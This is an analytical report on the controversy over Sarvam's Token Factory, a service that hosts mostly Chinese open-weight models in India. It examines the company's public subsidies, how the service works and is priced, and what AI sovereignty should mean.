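# Does hosting foreign open-weight models count as AI sovereignty? The debate over Sarvam's Token Factory

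## What Sarvam launched and why people objected

Sarvam is an AI company in Bengaluru that builds text and speech models for Indian languages. In November 2026 it opened Token Factory, a service that lets businesses and developers use Sarvam's main model alongside models from other companies, most of them Chinese, all running on chips in India. The launch started an argument about AI sovereignty, broadly the aim that a country should control the AI it depends on. Critics accused Sarvam of taking public support in the name of sovereignty and then abandoning that aim. Sarvam replied that the service is consistent with it, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which oversees India's public AI programme, sided with the company.

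Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam in August 2023. Its products, according to the company's *India's Full-Stack Sovereign AI Platform*, include voice agents that handle calls for lenders and insurers, and software that the Prime Minister's Office uses to dub his radio talks into 11 languages. Sarvam trained its flagship model, Sarvam 105B, from scratch rather than adapting another developer's model. It got the computing power through the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme of roughly ₹10,370 crore (₹103.7 billion) for domestic AI. Sarvam is now working on a model with a trillion parameters, nearly ten times as large.

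Sovereignty has been Sarvam's selling point throughout. On its home page, the company uses the slogan "Sovereign by design" and promises AI "developed and operated entirely in India".

### One request through Token Factory

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model predicts text well. The "105B" in Sarvam 105B means that it has 105 billion weights. Whoever has the file can run the model. Some developers keep the file private and sell access to the model. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run under a licence, though usually without seeing the training data.

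DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released V4.1 Flash this way on 9 September 2026 and published revised weights on 17 October, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. Sarvam runs the October version, so its catalogue lists the model with "1017" after the name.

Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. For large models, it takes the same kind of expensive chip as training, the GPU. Token Factory lets customers use these models without the expense of owning GPUs. For example, a programmer at a firm in Pune who wants to ask a question about a long contract can write a few lines of code that send both to Sarvam's servers, along with the name of the chosen model and a key that identifies the account. The interface that accepts such requests is called an API. Sarvam's API uses OpenAI's format, so a programmer whose software already works with OpenAI's models can switch by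 changing the address, the key and the model's name.

Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) describes three layers between the request and the reply: a control plane, a cache and an inference engine. The control plane routes the request to GPUs that can handle it and adds or removes capacity as demand changes.

The engine then handles the text as tokens, small units that average roughly four letters in English, and works in two stages. In the first stage, prefill, it processes the whole prompt, here the contract and the question, and keeps the intermediate results that the model will need to write the answer. In the second stage, decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each position, the model calculates how likely every possible next token is, and the engine picks one and adds it to the text. Sarvam's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash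 1017* gives a speed of about 80 tokens per second for the standard version of that model and more than 200 for a faster, more expensive one.

The cache matters when the Pune firm asks a second question about the same contract. Because the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one, the engine can reuse the stored results of the first prefill instead of processing the contract again. Sarvam's prices reflect the saving. For V4.1 Flash, it charges ₹14 per million tokens of fresh input, ₹0.25 per million tokens of cached input, and ₹55 per million tokens of output. If the contract runs to 100,000 tokens and each answer to 1,000, the first request costs about ₹1.46 and the second about 8 paise. This kind of repetition is normal for AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps and send the model the whole growing record at each one. In an account of how it tunes its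 own system, vLLM (2026), an open-source inference software project, notes that such work typically involves long prompts and heavy reuse of their opening parts.

DeepSeek made the weights, but it has no part in answering these requests. Sarvam runs a copy of the weights on its own machines, so Token Factory customers send their questions to Sarvam rather than to DeepSeek, as they would with DeepSeek's own app. Local hosting means running a model on computers inside the country, whoever made the model.

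### The catalogue

Early accounts differed on what Sarvam was selling. Business Standard listed seven models, five of them Chinese. The technology columnist Satyen K. Bordoloi counted eight, six of them Chinese, and included Alibaba's Qwen, which the newspaper had left out. Sarvam's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits* confirms the longer list.

| Model | Developer | Country | Input, ₹ per million tokens | Output, ₹ per million tokens | Who can use it |
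|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam | India | 10 | 25 | Any customer |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 14 | 55 | Any customer |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China | 115 | 350 | Approved organisations |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | China | 126 | 390 | Any customer |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | China | 13.5 | 45 | Any customer |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 200 | 950 | Approved organisations |
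| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba | China | 18 | 230 | Approved organisations |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | United States | 35 | 90 | Any customer |

The prices for Sarvam 105B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are introductory and run to the end of 2026. Sarvam also sells three models that do not write text, which is why nobody counted them. Sarvam's own Prism and a model named Clef return probabilities, and Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 turns text into lists of numbers.

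Critics objected that six of the eight text models were Chinese. That figure is correct, but it overstates the Chinese share available to an ordinary developer who signs up. Sarvam enables V4 Pro, Kimi and Qwen separately for each organisation, and developers without that access can choose from five text models, three of them Chinese.

Sarvam had served Chinese models before November. By August 2026 it was already offering Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Google's Gemma 4 to selected customers in a trial, and it ran a similar trial of an earlier DeepSeek model. Sarvam's August documentation, *Open-Source Models*, warned that the outside models were "not tuned for Indian languages" and recommended them only for tasks that Sarvam's own models could not do, such as processing images or very long documents. Those trials drew no comparable outcry. In November, Sarvam gave the service a name, added more models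 and opened much of it to anyone.

The sources also disagree, less seriously, about the launch date. Bordoloi gives 16 November, but Business Standard reported on the evening of Tuesday 17 November that Sarvam had announced the opening in a blog post that day. Because that report was written on the day itself, 17 November is more likely to be the date of the announcement, though the service may already have been working the day before.

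### From the "digital colony" speech to the ministry's reply

The launch came at a bad time for Sarvam. On 9 November Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) had reported that the government might ask critical sectors, including defence and aerospace, to prioritise indigenous models, meaning those developed in India, and to avoid the most advanced foreign systems. Sarvam looked like an obvious beneficiary because in late October it had announced a joint framework with the headquarters of India's integrated defence staff for bringing AI into the army, navy and air force.

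Raghavan had been warning publicly against foreign AI. Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026) reported his warning on 31 October. On 17 November, the day Sarvam announced the Token Factory, Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported a longer version from his keynote at the Bengaluru Tech Summit.

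Raghavan told the audience that many Indians are proud that their country is the largest user of ChatGPT, but that they should not be. He said that when someone in India asks a foreign system a question, the data leaves the country and helps train the model abroad, which then improves and gets more users. In his words, India was "exporting data and importing intelligence". He compared this to India's position as a colony a century ago, when it exported cotton and imported cloth, and warned that "there is a danger we may become a digital colony".

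The speech expresses a worry that Indian data flows out and enriches foreign developers, and a separate worry that India rents its AI when it should be building its own models. A service that runs DeepSeek's weights in an Indian data centre is aimed at the first worry but does nothing directly about the second, because customers are still renting a model made abroad. Sarvam's founders could therefore present Token Factory as the speech put into practice, while their critics cited the same speech as proof of hypocrisy.

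The backlash came within two days, mostly online. Saritha Rai of Bloomberg interviewed both founders, and Business Standard published the interview on 19 November as *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). The article traced the anger to Sarvam's history as one of the first local startups to receive subsidised computing power and the "poster child" of a national effort. "We haven't changed our motto," Kumar said. "We continue to build AI models for India." He added that selling tokens would help pay for that work. Raghavan argued that the service keeps Indian users' data inside the country and said the chips are "entirely funded by private money."

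Kumar made the same point in a post on X. Sarvam had used subsidised GPUs to train its 105B model, he wrote, but "We serve multiple open-weight models on GPUs we have privately procured". He also countered the charge of dependence by saying that India uses a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them.

The signed commentary that followed was milder than the mood online. *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026), published by Sify on 19 November, mostly defended the company. "The naysayers have a point. But only half of one," Bordoloi wrote. He argued that Token Factory does on Indian soil what companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI already do elsewhere, that the Chinese models are cheap and capable, that their licences allow Sarvam to offer them, and that a startup has to survive before it can do the harder research. But he also accepted the complaint about public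 funds. Because Sarvam has had so much government support, he wrote, "public money is going into subsidising GPUs that are primarily hosting Chinese models", at least "in a way".

Bordoloi's evidence does not fully support that concession. He infers it from the fact that Sarvam received support, and it contradicts what both founders had said about which chips run the service. He could more carefully have argued that public help with training leaves a company with more of its own money to spend on other things. That complaint about indirect benefit is much weaker than the claim that taxpayers are paying for the chips that run DeepSeek.

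In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, corporate adviser Srinath Sridharan and security and digital policy researcher Anand Venkatanarayanan took a different line on 24 November, directing most of their criticism at the government. They called the questions about Sarvam's public support "legitimate" and held that a company which takes such support must answer for the capabilities it was expected to develop. But they treated Sarvam's move as a consequence of the government favouring a few chosen companies while neglecting the wider industry that would make AI businesses viable. They also worried that India has no mature security standard for companies that run models for others, wherever the models come from, a concern absent from most of the online argument.

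The government responded on 25 November, when S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary and most senior civil servant, told reporters that "we do not see any misuse" of the support Sarvam had received, according to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). He said that AI companies need revenue, that several other startups had approached the ministry with similar offerings, and that government departments also use open-weight models because this keeps their data in the country.

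### Two complaints, often made as one

Most people arguing about Token Factory conflated two largely unrelated objections: that Sarvam misused public support, and that foreign models, wherever they are hosted, cannot make a country sovereign in AI.

The objection to hosting foreign models is separate from the objection about public subsidies. If Sarvam had never received a subsidised GPU, nobody could accuse it of misusing public support, but a critic who thinks Chinese models have no place in a sovereign AI policy would have just as much reason to object. If Sarvam had instead hosted only Indian models on GPUs that the government had subsidised for training, the first objection would disappear, but the ministry would still have reason to question how its money was used.

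The two complaints also call for different evidence. Whether Sarvam misused its support depends on the terms on which it got the GPUs and on which machines now run the service, and an auditor could establish both. Krishnan's finding addresses this complaint, and he said the finding was based partly on "what Sarvam has told us". An audit could not settle the other complaint, because people can agree on every fact about the service and still disagree about what sovereignty requires. Krishnan's remark that government departments also use open-weight models addresses this second complaint, but only the part about data.

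Under Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's principle of accountability, a company that takes public support must answer for the capabilities it was meant to build. By that standard, the test for Sarvam is whether it produces good Indian models. Selling access to Kimi doesn't count towards that, and it would count against Sarvam only if it drew people, chips or attention away from the models the public helped pay for. Nobody in the dispute has produced evidence that it does.

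Much of the force of the sovereignty complaint came from Sarvam's own description, "developed and operated entirely in India." That was fair when the company sold its own models, and customers had little reason to ask whether the promise of sovereignty depended on where a model was developed or where it was operated. Since the November launch, the whole catalogue is still operated in India, but only a small part of it was developed there.

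The founders and their critics disagree about what makes a token Indian. When Kumar says India imports most of its tokens, he is counting by where the computing happens, so a token that DeepSeek's model produces in an Indian data centre counts as made in India. His critics count by who made the model, so they consider the same token Chinese. Raghavan's comparison with cotton and cloth doesn't settle this. The mills that Indian owners built in Bombay in the nineteenth century made cloth that India would otherwise have imported, but they ran largely on machinery from Lancashire and kept buying looms from England for a long time.

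## Check what the public money paid for

The amount Sarvam received from the government is mostly on record, though official figures disagree. The terms are harder to find. IndiaAI, the arm of MeitY that runs the IndiaAI Mission, published general conditions for applicants, but neither it nor Sarvam appears to have published the agreement they signed.

### What Sarvam received

On 30 January 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, invited companies and researchers to propose Indian foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many uses. According to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), successful teams would get grants or computing credits as they reached agreed milestones, and the government might later invest in them in exchange for shares.

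IndiaAI had received 506 proposals by the end of April. It chose Sarvam's first, on 26 April, and three more startups later. According to *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model*, Sarvam was to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters for use in government and public services. IndianStartupNews' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4000 Nvidia GPUs* reported that Vaishnaw described a smaller model, saying that one with 70 billion parameters and Sarvam's innovations could "compete with some of the best in the world".

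Sarvam later built models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the larger of which is close to the promised size. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw named both when he told Parliament in July 2026 which models the mission had supported. There is no public record of whether Sarvam met its milestones, but the ministry has kept funding it. In November, Krishnan said support for the trillion-parameter model continues but gave no figure, webindia123 reported.

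The support was mainly computing time. Sarvam got access to 4,096 Nvidia H100s, which are high-end GPUs, from Yotta Data Services, an Indian data-centre company. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* put the subsidy at ₹98.68 crore against a total cost of ₹246.71 crore. The allocation ran for six months, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*.

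Sarvam rented these chips from Yotta for six months, after which it had a trained model but no subsidised hardware from that allocation. The allocation dates from 2025, so it had almost certainly run out long before Token Factory opened in November 2026. If subsidised GPUs are serving DeepSeek's model today, they must come from a later grant, and the obvious candidate is the continuing support for the trillion-parameter model.

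### One GPU bill

MeitY asked data-centre companies to bid for the right to supply subsidised GPUs to users it approves. The lowest bid for each type of chip set the price, and other bidders could join the scheme by matching it. The IndiaAI Mission pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill.

E2E Networks, an Indian cloud company, made the lowest bid for the version of the H100 that Sarvam used, at ₹139 per GPU per hour for customers who committed to six months. Yotta would have had to match that price. Those numbers are enough to reconstruct Sarvam's bill, if we count six months as 180 days.

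| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | 4,096 GPUs × 24 hours × 180 days | 17.7 million GPU-hours |
| Full bill | 17.7 million × ₹139 | ₹246.0 crore |
| Government's share | 40% of the bill | ₹98.4 crore |
| Sarvam's share | 60% of the bill | ₹147.6 crore |
| Sarvam's hourly price | 60% of ₹139 | ₹83.40 per GPU |

The total comes within 0.3% of the reported cost, and storage or similar extras could explain the gap. The reported subsidy is almost exactly 40% of the reported cost, which fits Kumar's description of a 40% discount. The lower price that ministers often quote, about ₹65 per hour, covers all the chips in the scheme, including much cheaper ones.

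On paper, the tender saved Sarvam more than the subsidy did. MeitY listed a market price of ₹400.50 per hour for the same chip on the same terms, which would have made the bill about ₹709 crore. Taxpayers did not pay for that reduction, because the suppliers agreed to charge less. List prices are a poor guide to what a customer renting thousands of GPUs would pay. Still, Sarvam got the tender price through the programme, and the subsidy figure does not include that benefit.

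### 40% or the whole bill?

The government's accounts of its contribution are inconsistent. *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB), puts Sarvam's "financial and compute support" at ₹246.72 crore, which is the whole bill. That fits a claim Outlook Business took from the news site Moneycontrol, that the government pays the full computing cost of training foundation models and applies the 40% rate to other work, such as inference. But PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026), published the same month, puts the support at "up to 25% of compute costs", through a mix of grants and equity.

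The two larger figures could be reconciled if the government subsidised 40% of the bill and financed some or all of the rest in return for a claim on Sarvam's shares. Some evidence supports this. Kumar has described the arrangement as compute for equity. In June 2026, Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, citing the Economic Times, reported that Sarvam had given the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that must later turn into shares. The government expected to end up with 1–2% of the company in a funding round that valued it at about $1.5 billion.

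A stake of that size would be worth $15–30 million, or roughly ₹130–265 crore at the 2025 exchange rate of about ₹88 to the dollar. At the same valuation, ₹98.68 crore would buy about 0.7% of Sarvam, and the full bill about 1.9%. This suggests that the government put in more than the 40%, but the evidence is weak because such debentures often convert at a discount, which gives the holder extra shares.

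The government therefore contributed between ₹99 crore and ₹247 crore to the first round of training, and at least part of that looks like an investment. If the debentures have converted, the government owns a small stake in Sarvam and stands to gain if Token Factory makes money.

### What Sarvam owed in return

The call for proposals is the closest thing to a public list of duties, and the Malayalam newspaper Janmabhumi reproduced much of it in English. Applicants had to train on diverse Indian data, address Indian needs in fields such as health and farming, guard against bias and obey India's data-protection and IT laws. The company would own the resulting model, but the government would have a perpetual licence to use it for public purposes. The parts Janmabhumi printed contain no rule against hosting other developers' models.

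IndiaAI also asked applicants to show that they could survive commercially, with financial projections and a plan to sustain the model after the funding ended. Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who then headed the mission, told applicants that "the selected model will be monetised" and that the government would remain free to use it for public good, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. He added that a proposed model could build on an existing open-source one if the applicant persuaded the experts. The ministry was willing to consider funding a model adapted from someone else's weights, so it is unlikely to have treated foreign weights as forbidden.

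Sarvam also publicly promised to release its models under permissive licences, after Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify, asked why privately funded startups could release their work openly while Sarvam's taxpayer-subsidised models stayed closed. Outlook Business reported that Kumar also pointed to a pledge to build uses in the public interest and lower the cost of inference in India. Token Factory arguably helps lower that cost, since it sells inference in India at low prices, though nobody in 2025 seems to have expected the models on offer to be mostly Chinese.

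The public documents are therefore all compatible with Token Factory, but they are not the contract. IndiaAI said in *Information Webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models* that the teams it chose would sign "formal funding or investment agreements". Those agreements could limit what else a company does, or require it to tell the ministry before it enters a new line of business. A critic who alleges a breach has to name the term that Sarvam broke, and so far none has been able to.

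### What an audit would have to show

In his post about privately procured GPUs, Kumar also wrote that Sarvam had obtained them "without any government support", according to webindia123. Krishnan based his finding of no misuse on Sarvam's own account and "the experience that people have". He did not explain that phrase or mention any inspection of invoices or usage records.

His finding deserves some weight, because the ministry knows the terms of the agreement and outsiders do not. But MeitY is not neutral, because it chose Sarvam, has praised it in public and is still funding it, and the government expects to own shares in it. An independent auditor would need to do more than ask the company.

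The auditor would first read the agreement to see which uses of the subsidised GPUs it allows, then find the machines that run Token Factory. Purchase or lease contracts would show who supplied those machines, and bank records would show who paid. The auditor would also compare their serial numbers with those of the machines that Yotta or any other supplier has set aside for Sarvam under the mission.

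Usage records matter as well, because a company can rent GPUs for one job and quietly use them for another. Training and inference look different in these records. A large training run keeps thousands of GPUs working together for days or weeks, exchanging data mainly with one another. A service such as Token Factory handles separate requests from outside, and its load rises and falls with its customers' working day. The records for the trillion-parameter allocation would be the most important to check, since that project is going on while Token Factory is open.

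Sarvam would not necessarily have broken the rules if Token Factory ran on subsidised GPUs. Inference can qualify for the 40% rate, according to Outlook Business, so a startup could in principle apply for subsidised GPUs to serve models, and the ministry could approve it. But getting subsidised GPUs to train an Indian model and then using them to serve DeepSeek's would be misuse, and would also make Kumar's statement false.

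His statement covers any kind of government help, so a thorough audit would also check whether Token Factory runs on state-backed equipment. Sarvam is working with the governments of Odisha and Tamil Nadu on large AI data centres, according to PIB, but nothing suggests that Token Factory uses equipment from either project.

### Does help with training free money for hosting?

Even if Kumar is right about the GPUs, critics can still make the weaker complaint that public help with training leaves Sarvam more of its own money for hosting.

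How much money the subsidy freed for hosting depends on what Sarvam would have done without it. If Sarvam would have trained the same model at full price, the subsidy saved it about ₹99 crore, which it could have spent on hosting. But if it would have trained a much smaller model, or none, the subsidy freed little or nothing, because it paid for training that would not otherwise have happened. A 40% subsidy might even have drawn private money into training, since Sarvam had to find the other ₹148 crore somewhere. That last point would not hold if the government in effect covered the whole bill.

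Sarvam had also raised much more money from private investors by the time it launched the service. Business Standard (2026) reported that it raised $234 million in June 2026, including $150 million from the IT company HCLTech. At the 2025 exchange rate, that is about ₹2,060 crore, some twenty times the ₹98.68 crore subsidy. Even if the subsidy had freed up an equal amount of Sarvam's own money, it would have added little to what the company could already spend on GPUs.

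Government backing may have helped Sarvam raise that money by showing investors that the state had examined the company and wanted it to succeed. This is probably the most valuable indirect benefit, though no audit could put a precise figure on it. But government backing can't have been enough on its own, because most of the other startups the mission supports have raised only a fraction as much, according to TelecomLive's *AI mission startups face funding gap*.

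The indirect benefit is therefore real in principle but probably small compared with Sarvam's private capital. It also isn't misuse. Any subsidy for one part of a business can help the rest, and a government that wants to prevent this has to write limits into the agreement.

### Why people expected something else

Other Indian companies had hosted Chinese models without this kind of backlash. In early 2025, Yotta launched a chatbot that ran DeepSeek's R1 model in its own Indian data centre. At about the same time, Krutrim, the AI company started by Ola's founder Bhavish Aggarwal, put DeepSeek models on its cloud. E2E Networks and a smaller service called IndieRouter also host foreign models. On the day he opened the call for proposals in January 2025, Vaishnaw said India would host DeepSeek on its own servers to address privacy concerns.

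Yotta, the most useful comparison, earns money from the IndiaAI Mission by renting out subsidised GPUs, including the ones Sarvam trained on. If people objected to every company that takes public money and hosts Chinese models, they should have objected to Yotta first. But Yotta supplies computing power, and nobody expected it to produce an Indian equivalent of DeepSeek. Krutrim did present itself as a maker of Indian AI, but it had not won the government's backing. It applied alongside Sarvam, according to Inc42's *Sarvam, Gnani Likely To Get Incentives For Building AI Models*, but was not among the first four that IndiaAI chose.

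Sarvam had public funding and a strong reputation within government. When IndiaAI had approved only four model builders, about 88% of the subsidies it had given out had gone to Sarvam. In May 2025 Vaishnaw urged the teams to aim for the global top five in their sectors (PIB, 2025). Amit Shah, the home minister, said in February 2026 that Sarvam showed why the future belongs to India. PIB described everything on Sarvam's platform as "developed, deployed, and governed entirely in India", which is very close to the company's own marketing.

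The same government profile mentions that one of Sarvam's business products "integrates seamlessly with any model". So Sarvam had never limited its customers to Indian models, and the government knew it. But people who had heard about Sarvam mainly from ministers and slogans could reasonably have thought otherwise. The company's "Sovereign by design" slogan encouraged that belief, and the government had good reason not to correct it, since it made the government's own programme look successful.

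Their disappointment is understandable, but it isn't evidence of misuse. Sarvam owes taxpayers what it agreed to in return for their support. It is also responsible for its advertising, and a customer who believed every model on the platform was Indian would have a fair complaint about that.

### Is the policy of picking champions to blame?

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame the government for favouring a few chosen companies. They want it to create conditions in which many kinds of AI company can start, compete and fail, including those that make chips, data, security products and software for running models. They also object to committees deciding who gets GPUs, and argue that founders need to be able to criticise policy without fear of the consequences.

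Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan rely mainly on an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals on IndiaAI's compute portal up to 8 October 2026. Sixteen approvals, which ThePrint's headline attributes to nine model builders, accounted for about 83% of the subsidies IndiaAI had committed (₹1,058 crore of ₹1,275 crore). Government departments and public companies got another 12.5%. Researchers, students and fellows got 0.8%, with some receiving only ₹18, and everyone else got less than 4%.

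Other figures broadly support this. *India AI Mission* (2026), published in February by the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, put the share going to model builders at over 85%. Kumar's figure of about 20 recipient startups also makes sense if he was counting only model builders, since Vaishnaw told Parliament in July that the mission had chosen 20 model proposals. It would be far too low for the whole scheme, because the mission had already approved projects from 46 startups and small businesses by March, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

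Sarvam's known subsidy of ₹98.68 crore is about 9% of what the model builders received and just under 8% of the total. Those shares are too low if Sarvam has received further grants for its trillion-parameter model. Readers can check this in IndiaAI's public register, *Number of Our Users*, which lists the subsidy, bill and duration for each allocation.

BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, won more support from the mission than Sarvam did. It was awarded ₹988 crore, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*. That award and Sarvam's subsidy add up to more than the ₹1,058 crore ThePrint counted for all the model builders, so the BharatGen figure must include support that the portal doesn't record as a compute subsidy.

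Official figures for computing time are also hard to reconcile. ANI's report of the July answer to Parliament gives 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, but Sarvam's first six months alone would have come to 17.7 million. The July figure must leave out some of the largest users or measure something else. The public can't easily tell how the mission has divided its GPUs, which supports Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's call for more transparency.

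Their case against concentration is less convincing when it rests on shares of money. Training a large model costs far more than most research, so any programme that pays for even a handful will spend most of its compute budget on them. If a government split the budget equally among applicants, it would fund many small experiments and no large models, because a team can't train a model like Sarvam 105B on a few dozen GPUs. The better test is whether good researchers and small companies who apply for modest amounts get them. The ₹18 grants suggest that some don't, unless those users asked for very little.

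The mission has also widened its support, from four model builders in the first phase to 20 proposals by July 2026. A committee still chooses what to support, but 20 projects, the largest led by a public university, are hard to describe as a bet on one or two champions.

The ministry, however, had enough money to give researchers many times what they got without taking any GPUs away from Sarvam, so a shortage of money doesn't explain why so little reached them. The government cut the mission's budget for 2025–26 from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore partway through the year and set aside ₹1,000 crore for the next, according to Takshashila Institution. With the ₹19 crore spent the year before, that makes about ₹1,819 crore over three years, in a programme that was supposed to spend more than ₹10,000 crore in five.

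The weakest part of the argument is the link to Token Factory. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan present Sarvam's decision to host foreign models as a result of the policy, but Together AI and Fireworks AI made the same decision, and neither is a national champion. Indian customers want cheap, capable models, just as those companies' customers do. A broader industrial policy might have given India more companies and better security standards, but some of those companies would very likely sell access to DeepSeek too.

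## Decide what sovereignty should secure

Whether running a Chinese model in India makes the country more sovereign depends on what AI sovereignty is supposed to secure, and people use the phrase with different aims in mind. CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, called the term "politically potent but analytically ambiguous" in its account of a June 2026 workshop.

### Why there is no single test

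*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereign AI as the capability to govern important AI systems in line with national law and the public interest, while keeping enough practical control over data, computing power, safety and the adaptation of models. In *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026), Tanner, Kerry and colleagues define it as a range of strategies that make a country better able to make its own decisions about critical AI. Under either definition, a country could in principle be sovereign without making its own models.

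The World Economic Forum has defined sovereign AI more strictly, as a way for a country to depend less on foreign technology by "developing domestic AI capabilities", according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Yet the Forum's *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* puts strategic control and resilience ahead of self-sufficiency.

Suppose a bank in Mumbai runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers, adapts it to its needs and answers to Indian regulators. The bank has a good claim to sovereignty if the test is whether Indians govern the system, but a poor one if the test is whether Indians developed the model. The reverse is true of an Indian laboratory that trains its own model but runs it on rented servers in Virginia.

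Governments and companies also define sovereignty to suit what they are selling. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told governments they could have sovereign AI straight away by adopting American technology. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, quotes him as promising infrastructure, data, models and policies "within your borders, under your control". But Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) pointed out that the chips, the most advanced models and the cloud services would still come from the United States or remain under its control.

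The Indian government's wording doesn't settle whether hosting foreign models counts as sovereignty. When the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, it said the programme would "build domestic capacities to ensure the tech sovereignty of India", according to PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. The plan included indigenous models and a marketplace where developers could get AI as a service and pre-trained models. The announcement did not specify whose models the marketplace would offer, so it could closely resemble Token Factory.

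Later documents lean towards Indian-made models. The call for proposals that Sarvam answered was for models "trained on Indian datasets", according to IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models*. *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*, on the government information site Vikaspedia, presents indigenous models as the way of "ensuring sovereign AI capabilities".

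But PIB's February 2026 paper on India's AI stack uses the word both ways. In its passage on models, the purpose of "sovereign" development is to reduce dependence on "external model ecosystems". In its passage on data centres, the aim is to keep infrastructure "within national jurisdiction", and the paper counts spending in India by Microsoft, Amazon and Google towards that aim. Critics and defenders of Token Factory can therefore both quote the government accurately.

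### Four goals and a question for each

*AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), recommends asking why a government wants to reduce its dependence and which layer of the technology it wants more control over. The four goals below are this report's own answers to the first question, set out so that readers can check each one against a real service.

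| Goal | Question to put to a hosting service | Where to look for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data control | Who besides the customer can read the requests and replies, or force someone to hand them over? | Contracts, access logs, ownership of the operator and the data centre |
| Continuity of service | If every foreign supplier stopped cooperating today, what would still work in a year? | A disconnection drill, licences, spare hardware |
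| Control of model behaviour | If an Indian tester finds a harmful answer, can someone in India correct the model and show that the correction worked? | The same test, run again on a fixed version |
| Ability to build models | How much of its income from hosting does the operator spend on training models in India? | Company accounts, models released |

A service can do well on one goal and badly on another. A secure service hosted in Hyderabad might keep every request private while running a model that nobody in India knows how to correct. A company might train excellent Indian models on an American cloud that the US government could order to stop serving the company. Policies can also advance one goal at the expense of another. Stanford HAI notes that strict rules keeping data inside a country can strengthen regulators while limiting research with foreign partners.

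The questions cover practice as well as legal rights because the two can differ. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) separates legal sovereignty, which covers ownership, jurisdiction and access, from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. A licence may entitle an Indian company to run a model forever, but only a drill will show whether its engineers can do so without help from abroad.

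Computing power is not on the list because it is a means to other aims. A country wants its own chips to keep services running or to train models, and both aims are already on the list.

Leaving out economic benefit is harder to defend. Many governments want sovereign AI partly for that reason, and Raghavan's cotton-and-cloth comparison was partly about who makes the money. But a country can earn well from technology it doesn't control, as India has for decades through its software-services companies. That income counts toward the fourth goal only when it helps India make models.

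Before Token Factory, Sarvam sold several of these goals together. In July, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) summarised the company's promise as processing an Indian user's voice on Indian servers, under Indian law, with a model that understood the user's dialect. Customers can now buy the Indian servers without the Indian model, so they have to decide which part they want.

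### "Local hosting is enough"

*Let’s make China work for us, securely* (2026), an opinion piece first published by Hindustan Times, makes the most developed case for local hosting. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Dependence on a foreign AI supplier is dangerous when the supplier can see your data or cut off your access.
2. A company that has published its weights can do neither to someone who runs a copy on separate machines.
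3. A Chinese model on Indian hardware is therefore a safer dependence than an American model reached through an API.

Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, made the same point about data when he defended the government's own use of open-weight models.

The conclusion, though, is only that local hosting is better than a foreign API, not that it is enough. The piece concedes that American companies design every GPU used for inference in India and that open weights don't change this. It also calls for India to build its own skill in testing and fine-tuning models.

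Critics should challenge the first premise, because it leaves out what the model has already learned. The piece compares a Chinese laboratory to a textbook's authors, who are not "in the loop" when someone reads it in another country. The comparison works well for privacy but badly for influence, because governments care a great deal about who writes their textbooks, even though the authors never find out who reads them.

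HFS Research, a technology analyst firm, is harsher about domestic hosting. It uses the term "fantasy sovereign AI" for a domestic data centre that an American company runs with American chips, software and models. Token Factory has an Indian operator, so the criticism applies to its hardware and most of its models but not to its operator.

### "Only indigenous models count"

People who hold this view usually make arguments about both culture and skill. The cultural argument is that a model picks up the languages and assumptions of its training data, and running it in another country doesn't change them. Meinhardt and colleagues found that companies such as Widelabs in Brazil and Awarri in Nigeria use this argument to sell their models.

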